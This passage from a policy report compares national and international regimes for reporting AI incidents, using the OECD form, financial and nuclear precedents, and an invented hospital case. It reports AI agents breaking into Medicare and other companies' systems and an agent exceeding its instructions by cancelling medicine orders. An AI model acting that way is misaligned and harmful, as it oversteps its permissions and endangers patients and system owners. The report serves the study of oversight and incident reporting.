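A separate Indian plan covers AI in telecommunications, power and energy. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* says companies, developers and public institutions would report system failures, unexpected results and harmful effects to a central database. "Unexpected results" is a low threshold that could bring in useful near misses, but unless the guidelines define the term, it could also include every unusual forecast from a power company's software.

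CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting*, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes a database authority with its own governance structure. It also discusses the limits of existing AI databases and ordinary IT incident procedures. Unlike a web form, an authority with its own staff could follow up on missing details.

### Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI law in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill's incident clause covers risks to life, breaches of fundamental rights, interruptions of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. The trigger is similar to the EU's, but a risk to life is enough. The regulator could also order a company to limit or reverse the effects of an incident. Under this clause, the hospital would report the agent's behaviour directly, and the regulator would have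 a reason to ask who else used the agent.

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa rely on data protection laws. In the hospital case, the Kenyan software firm might have no duty to report anything at home, because no unauthorised person obtained personal data and the injured patients were abroad. Kenya's government could then learn from the news that a Kenyan company's software had put patients in danger.

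The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, guides member states' policies but does not bind them, so a company has no reporting duty under it.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In April 2026, Australia still intended to keep existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach in September, the prime minister's department led a rapid review. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but initially withheld the review.

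PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour as well as for cyber incidents caused by agents. Misaligned behaviour can occur without hurting anyone, so a duty to report it could be much wider than California's reporting duty.

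The review also asks for ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a suggestion to give those who disclose protections like Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that companies give them about a cyberattack.

The recommendations Australia accepted created no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) made the change sound more definite by putting a mandate in its headline. But ministers went further than the review. They plan to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly"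 of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, wants reporting to happen "immediately", though how fast that is in practice will depend on when the reporting period begins under the bill.

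The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Ordinary hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the main US statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. People at OpenAI may not have intended the Medicare break-in. A reasonable-steps test avoids that problem because it depends on how the company ran its agents.

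The offence could also discourage reporting, since a report might lead to a prosecution. A limited-use rule would reduce that risk if it kept reports out of court, as US law does for banks' suspicious activity reports.

A separate parliamentary committee wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. A mandate matters more for companies that are less forthcoming. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

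### The United Kingdom

Britain has expertise in AI incidents but no power to compel reports of them. The AI Security Institute discovered and published its own case involving Mythos 5 in August. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting among ten critical gaps in British AI policy, along with weak protection for whistleblowers.

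The UK government announced new AI security plans in October, including changes to legislation and incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). It could also collect reports of AI incidents in its own departments first, as Shaffer Shane recommended in *AI incident reporting*, an earlier paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That would not require a new law. A department might report, for instance, that an AI system had wrongly stopped people's benefits. Officials would learn how to handle reports before they had to judge one from OpenAI or Google.

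### Who would read the reports

Even a rich country with a capable cyber agency can struggle with a first report, as Australia did. The rapid review found that its procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

Services Australia had already agreed to ten recommendations on cyber incidents in an earlier audit by the national audit office, ANAO. ANAO also recorded that 82% of the government bodies it covered assessed themselves as having an incident response plan. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) found that Australian agencies could be about as slow to report their own breaches as OpenAI had been with Medicare.

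Australia announced A$29.9 million for its AI Safety Institute in late 2025, but the institute will also have to test models, so not all of that money will go toward reading incident reports. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has questioned whether the government's new plan accounts for the people needed. It wants the government to define what skills an investigator of serious AI incidents must have.

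India's CERT-In handled more than two million cyber incidents in 2024, so it clearly has systems for high volumes. An unusual report about an agent could still get lost among so many. A simple remedy would be to add a checkbox to the form asking whether an AI system may have been involved, and to have a small team read every report where it is ticked.

Brazil's data protection authority already receives breach notices, and in 2025 the government turned it into a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts. South Africa's Information Regulator showed that it can act against its own government when it fined the justice department 5 million rand in 2023 for failing to comply with an order that followed a data breach. Kenya and Nigeria also have data protection authorities with powers to investigate. All four countries therefore have an agency that could receive reports about AI agents,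 but its data protection specialists might not know how to interpret a model's reasoning or a tool's activity log.

Receiving reports need not be expensive. NASA's aviation reporting system costs roughly $24 a report. At that rate, a country could process 1,000 reports for $24,000, though the figure would change with wages and the difficulty of the reports. Investigating an incident is far more demanding, as METR found at OpenAI. A small authority could reasonably receive reports and warn local users itself, and get outside help for the few cases that require a full investigation.

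Language affects who can report. South Africa has 12 official languages, and India's constitution lists 22. A customer may be able to explain in Tamil, but not in English, that an agent paid the wrong person. An authority could use AI to translate the complaint, but it should also keep the original, because a poor translation could make it unclear whether the agent made a payment or only asked permission to make one.

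### Power over foreign developers

Most of the companies that train the leading models are American or Chinese. The House of Commons committee describes them as outside Britain's jurisdiction, and smaller countries have even less influence over them. An authority in Kenya or Vietnam may need logs that are stored only in California.

South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. Vietnam requires foreign providers of certain high-risk systems to appoint one or set up a local business, although Tilleke & Gibbins says Decree 142 leaves it unclear how far this rule applies to services supplied from abroad. The authority can serve orders on a local representative. But the representative may not have access to the logs, so the law should also require the parent company to produce them.

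Australia is trying to gain influence by attracting AI companies. The rapid review recommends encouraging them to do research, training and safety work there, partly to "maximise leverage". The parliamentary committee would let companies train models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to new ones. Both ideas depend on Australia having something the companies want, such as data centre sites or skilled staff. They could also make a government reluctant to penalise a company it had worked hard to attract.

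A large market also gives a country power over foreign companies. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for about five weeks, until it named a legal representative and paid its fines. The same year, Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of users and their data. Meta warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but they stayed. These services had millions of local users. A developer might more readily withdraw from a country where it earns little, and even then a test agent in another country could still break into a local website.

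Companies sometimes leave a country rather than comply with its rules. India's 2022 directions required providers of virtual private networks, which hide users' locations and traffic, to record their customers' names and addresses and keep them for five years. Several foreign providers responded by removing their servers from India.

### What different governments want from reports

The dispute over the Indian directions also shows why people may distrust an incident reporting rule. The directions combined a reporting duty that would help victims of cyberattacks with a duty to keep records that could identify users. In 2023, the government exempted CERT-In from India's freedom of information law, making it harder for outsiders to check what it did with the information it received. An AI incident regime that collected full chat logs would raise the same concern on a larger scale, because people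 tell AI systems about their health, politics and relationships.

A country's choice of reportable harms can increase that risk. Vietnam's trigger includes harm to public order, and China's AI rules require reports of illegal content. Either rule could cover dangerous misinformation or a user's criticism of the government. Reporting regimes in the EU and California concentrate on other kinds of harm, so the same conversation with a model could be reportable in Vietnam but not in France.

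Countries in the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, want different things. Vietnam chose a compulsory state-run system with deadlines and the power to suspend AI systems. India preferred to rely on voluntary reporting and its existing laws. According to an Indian government explainer, PIB, the committee that drafted the guidelines had instructions to draw on both existing laws and developments abroad. Brazil's Senate included breaches of fundamental rights in its bill, and the African Union's strategy centres on AI's contribution to development.

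Some of these priorities concern harms that US laws on frontier AI barely cover. In the foreword to India's guidelines, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, emphasises preventing algorithmic bias and protecting vulnerable groups. Bias often causes harm through many small decisions. Suppose a government uses an agent to screen applications for food aid, and the agent rejects 8% of eligible applicants who write in a minority language but only 2% of those who write in the majority language. If 50,000 eligible people apply in each language, the agent wrongly rejects 3,000 more people who applied in the minority language than in the majority language.

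No single rejection in that example would look like a catastrophe. The agent didn't break into any system, and the authority might never see a death or a large financial loss that it could trace to the agent. A reporting trigger for this kind of harm would have to be based on decisions over a period, for example a difference in error rates between groups that exceeds a set amount. To know whether the difference had passed that threshold, the deployer would need to check a sample of its agent's decisions, which is more work than reporting a break-in.

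Concern about the cost of such work has already influenced the rules. Vietnam relaxed its draft deadlines, and in 2022 CERT-In gave small and medium-sized businesses three extra months to prepare for its directions. A small company in Lagos or Hyderabad that uses a foreign model would also benefit if the model's developer had to supply technical details the company cannot obtain itself.

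## Fitting national rules together

Governments that disagree about which harms matter are unlikely to adopt a single law on AI incidents. They could still agree on something smaller, such as what to call an event or which questions to put on a reporting form. The table sets out four degrees of agreement, from easiest to hardest.

| Degree | What it needs | What exists | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
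| Shared vocabulary | Common definitions of "incident", "hazard" and "serious", and a common way of counting | The OECD's definitions, which the EU's partly resemble | High, though counting remains unsettled |
| Common form | The same fields in the same format, with local additions | The OECD's reporting framework | High for countries that have not yet built a system |
| Mutual acceptance | Similar triggers, legal permission to pass reports on, and trust in the other authority | Little between countries; within the US, California can accept a federal standard | Moderate between close partners, low otherwise |
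| Common duty | The same trigger and deadline everywhere, and some way of enforcing them | Nothing for AI agents | Low, except for a very narrow duty |

Countries can use the same incident report form without imposing the same reporting duties. Brazil and Vietnam, for example, could ask companies the same questions about an incident but set different deadlines for answering them.

Experts disagree about how closely national rules should match. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. Most favoured global harmonisation, and some argued that without it companies could exploit differences between countries' rules. Others replied that countries differ too much in risk tolerance, institutions and politics. The report recommends "interoperability rather than uniformity", which means connecting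 national systems without making them identical.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD's form is the obvious place to start. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed it in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible fields from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, AI classification system and product recall portal. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory.

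| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone misused the system |
| People affected | – | Groups affected; effects on human rights; which OECD AI principles are involved |
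| Economic setting | – | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system is in use |
| Data and model | – | Link to training data; link to the model; licence terms; interaction between AI systems |
| Task | – | What the system was doing; its maximum autonomy |
| Other | – | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

A valid report can therefore leave out when and where the incident happened and whose system was involved. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a victim may not know these details, but not for a developer reporting its own agent. An authority that received two such reports might not be able to tell whether they described the same event. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory, and for company reports they should start with these.

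The form suits near misses reasonably well because its severity field runs from "hazard" to "disaster". It also covers autonomy and interactions between AI systems, both of which matter for agents. But it has no field for the tools or permissions an agent had, or for a case number to link reports filed in different countries.

No national authority appears to have adopted the whole OECD form so far, although there is interest in it. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the framework a step towards interoperable reporting.

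The OECD uses part of it in its own monitor, where language models fill in fields such as country and industry from news articles. In 2025, the OECD was still developing a way for the public to submit reports on the form, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In September 2026, its *AI Incidents* page still described a monitor that tracks incidents "as reported in the press".

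Shared definitions do not guarantee comparable counts. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. News of the Medicare breach came out over several weeks, so the monitor could count that one break-in more than once.

Most serious incidents under the EU's law would also be incidents under the OECD's definition, because the OECD includes any harm to health, property, communities or the environment, while the EU requires the harm to be serious. An authority could therefore classify these incidents under the OECD's definition without asking the company for more information.

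### A common format for banks

Financial regulators had a similar problem with outages and cyberattacks, because an international bank might have to report the same failure differently to each of many authorities. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, concluded in 2023 that a single rule for all of them was not feasible. In April 2025 it instead published a common format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE).

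FIRE has four parts, covering the report itself, the incident, its impact and its closure. A bank can fill in more of them as it learns more. A machine-readable version lets a bank's software send the same data to several authorities. Each authority keeps its own trigger and deadline and can choose to use only some of the fields.

FIRE has had modest results so far. British regulators drew on it when they proposed new incident reports for financial firms, and the FSB plans to review its adoption in 2027. There is no good evidence yet that the format has cut costs or helped authorities spot a shared problem. FIRE does show that regulators can agree on which questions to ask after giving up on a common rule. Their task was harder than that of AI authorities would be, because many of them already had their own forms.

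### How banks' reporting duties spread

The duty to report suspicious transactions has become nearly universal. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets standards that require countries to impose this duty on banks, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. No treaty compels these jurisdictions to comply, but officials from other countries review each country's laws and practice, and the FATF publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst.

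Listing works because foreign banks and investors read the lists. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to pass the laws the FATF wanted. By the FATF's own count, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but the FATF found much less progress in how well those laws worked in practice. A country can copy a reporting law in a year, but training people to use the reports takes far longer.

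FATF grey-listing has done considerable economic harm to poorer countries. The International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Nigeria and South Africa were on the list from February 2023 to October 2025, and Kenya joined it in February 2024. The FATF changed its criteria in 2024 to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and now normally exempts the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.

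This kind of pressure also falls unevenly. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on who really owns companies, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. The problem would be worse for an AI version, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and no group of countries could easily cut either off. Peer review without a list would be cheaper and fairer. Officials from Brazil and Kenya, for example, could examine how another country handles reports, publish their findings and adopt useful ideas in their own countries.

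### Regional investigators and uneven compliance

Some countries share air accident investigators because each has too few accidents to keep experts busy. Seven West African countries, including Nigeria and Ghana, set up the Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency. Several former Soviet republics use the Interstate Aviation Committee, based in Moscow. Countries could similarly share the cost of one team that knows how to read an AI agent's logs.

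But a shared body needs the trust of all its members. In December 2024, an Azerbaijani airliner crashed in Kazakhstan after damage that Azerbaijan blamed on Russian air defences. Azerbaijan's president rejected a proposal that the Interstate Aviation Committee investigate, saying Russian officials dominated it, and Kazakhstan led the investigation instead. A regional AI body would similarly need a way to let another investigator handle cases that involve its most powerful member.

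ICAO's audits show that practice can fall far short even of a long-established rule. ICAO scores each country on how much of the required safety oversight it has in place. The world average is roughly 70%, but scores range from below 30% to almost 100%. Accident investigation is one of the weakest areas, averaging little more than 50%. The airlines' trade association, IATA, found that investigators had published reports as required for only 57% of accidents between 2018 and 2023. The shortage of investigators and money persists even though Annex 13 dates from 1951.

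### One hospital incident, several authorities

The invented hospital case shows what a common form would change. A Kenyan firm built an agent on a US developer's model, and a Brazilian hospital group ran it on Irish servers. The agent cancelled 40 medicine orders, and two patients were seriously harmed. The table lists the filings that existing rules might require.

| Company | Recipient | Deadline | Is a filing due? |
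|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator | Monthly, or 72 hours after a death | Yes, in the monthly report on harm to patients |
| Hospital group | Brazil's data protection authority | Three working days | Perhaps, because the agent altered patients' records |
| Kenyan firm | Kenya's Data Commissioner | 72 hours | Probably not, because no outsider obtained personal data |
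| Irish cloud company | Irish data protection and cybersecurity authorities | Up to 72 hours | Probably not, because its servers worked normally |
| US developer | The EU's AI Office | 15 days under the Code of Practice | Unclear, because the harm was serious but happened outside the EU |
| US developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Unclear, because it depends on whether an agent that exceeds its instructions is out of the developer's control |

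Only the monthly report to Anvisa is clearly due, and Anvisa might treat the case as an ordinary medication error.

A common form would reduce the work of reporting without changing who must report. If four authorities each wanted a first notice, an update and a final report, the companies would currently have to write up to 12 documents. With a common form, they could write three and send each to all four authorities, adding a page of answers to each authority's own questions where necessary. Anvisa would still want medical details, and the AI Office would want the exact model version. A shared case number would also prevent one incident from being counted as four when it appears in four registers.

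The OECD's form would need changes before it could do this. Its country field records where the incident occurred, so it would list Brazil but not Kenya or Ireland. Organizations could also give conflicting answers in the autonomy field. The Kenyan firm might say that a pharmacist reviewed the agent's suggestions, as planned, while the hospital might say that the agent acted alone, as it did in practice.

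Countries would save more effort by accepting each other's reports. Brazil's data protection authority could treat a report to the AI Office as meeting its own requirement and get a copy from that office. But the Brazilian authority asks for notice within three working days, so a 15-day deadline would be too long.

Where a report goes can also depend on who built the agent. Suppose the same fault later injured a patient in Portugal, after the EU's high-risk rules had taken effect, and the agent counted as high-risk. The Kenyan firm would report to a Portuguese authority. If the US developer had built the agent on its own model, the report would have gone to the AI Office instead, under a rule that Pustozerova and colleagues describe. They consider it an open question how the law should deal with agents that operate across several jurisdictions. They raise the possibility that agents could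 interact only with systems that meet common legal requirements. For example, an agent would check that another system complies with EU privacy law before sending it personal data.

### What stands in the way

Differences in which events must be reported limit countries' ability to accept each other's reports more than differences in forms do. GovAI points out that OpenAI notified the EU about the attack on Hugging Face, while California considered the same event below its reporting threshold. If the EU had relied on California to pass on reports, it would have received nothing about the attack. Authorities can accept each other's reports only for events that both cover, so they would do best to start with a short shared list, such as deaths and confirmed break-ins.

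Confidentiality is a more practical difficulty, because a report that is secret in one country may become public in another through a court, a parliament or a freedom of information request. Australia's parliament released almost 100 pages of messages about the Medicare breach, and a developer that reads them may write its next notice more cautiously. Countries could agree that whoever first receives a report decides what others may publish, except for warnings that people need to protect themselves.

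National security concerns could stop reports from reaching other countries at all. In the United States, as Hoefer notes, a defence official is designing the process for AI companies to alert the government, and reports that enter a defence system may be hard to share outside it. Officials might also hesitate to tell another country about a weakness in its networks if their own intelligence agencies could use it. Requiring the company to warn the affected country directly would avoid this problem, provided that the company's home government could not forbid the warning.

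Distrust between the United States and China is the hardest obstacle. The two countries agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had already discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

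*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" for AI. Each commits its government to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the sentence containing that commitment doesn't define an incident or set a deadline. The next round of talks was due by November.

A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, China might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. China would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, and the company would be reluctant to hand over records that showed how its model worked. The US might have similar doubts about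 a Chinese explanation, since Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign of 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

A channel between governments also works only if officials answer it. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would give officials some practice using the channel before they need it in a crisis.

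### A duty to tell the affected country

A narrow common duty might still be achievable. It could require any developer or deployer to notify another country within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agent:

- got into a computer system there without the owner's permission;
- caused a death or serious injury there;
- is still in use there with a fault that has already caused such harm elsewhere.

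The company would tell the affected organisation as well as the government. It would not have to explain the cause, and the notice would not be an admission of fault. For a system such as RubyGems, which has users worldwide, the company would notify the country where the operator is based and leave the operator to warn its users.

This rule would have covered the Medicare breach. In the hospital case, Brazil already knows about the injuries. But if two of the other hospitals using the agent were in Mozambique, the Kenyan firm would have to warn Mozambique's government, which otherwise might not hear about the fault until a patient there was hurt.

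The closest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it. A country must immediately notify other countries if a radioactive release could affect them. The convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to accept. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military systems.

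The convention also shows that a duty to notify can't ensure that a country reports a release. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French scientists traced it to an area that included the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no country reported a release. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation with their own monitors, but a quiet break-in by an AI agent may leave the victim with nothing to detect. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore depend even more on the company being honest and searching its own records.

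Developers have given some reason to think they would accept the rule, though support is easier to give before anyone has drafted a trigger and a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that they were open to a legal duty to report, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had been trying to work out its own standard for when to notify, and that a law would mean companies did not have to decide alone.

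Enforcement would be strongest in the developer's home country, since a court in California can obtain records from a Californian company that a court in Maputo usually can't. But the US government may be unwilling to punish an American company for failing to warn Mozambique, so a voluntary pledge could come first. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have already signed the White House accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. A promise to notify affected countries would be a small addition, and smaller countries could make it a condition of selling to their governments.

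Every country would also need an address that somebody monitors. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread in a public inbox for a day and a half. Many countries already have a national cyber response team or a round-the-clock contact for cross-border cybercrime. Having that office monitor the address would cost little, as long as its staff knew which colleagues to call about other kinds of incidents, such as an injured patient.

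### Who could run it

The OECD has the most relevant experience, because it maintains both the common form and the incident monitor. According to IT-Online, the OECD recently launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process framework, in which companies voluntarily describe how they manage risks, and made it easier for small and medium-sized firms to take part. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examines what those companies say about their agents. The companies' reports may help an authority judge their precautions, but do not notify it of particular incidents.

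The OECD's main weakness is its membership. The Global Partnership on AI, which approved the common form in December 2024, includes non-OECD countries such as Brazil, India and Senegal, but not China or Kenya. Perset and colleagues thank contributors from Brazil, India and Mexico, but no official from an African government. Countries that did not help write the form may see it as another rich-country standard. The Future Society suggests that governments in the Global South and middle powers agree on positions before major meetings, and that international institutions pay for countries to build their own capacity.

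The United Nations includes nearly every country but moves slowly. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue meets only once a year, so neither is set up to receive urgent notices. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which makes it doubtful that it would require American developers to report to a UN office. The UN could more realistically train officials and keep the list of national contacts, since its telecommunications agency, the ITU, already works with nearly every government.

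The network of government AI institutes has technical knowledge and could help an authority understand an incident report. In late 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. The Future Society wants it to help standards bodies write interoperable reporting standards and to agree on protocols for sharing information. The institutes would be poorly placed to enforce a reporting duty, because most of them cannot compel companies to act and they depend on developers' goodwill for early access to models.

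Neither the network of institutes nor the Global Partnership includes all the countries in the hospital case. Kenya belongs only to the network, and Brazil belongs only to the Global Partnership.
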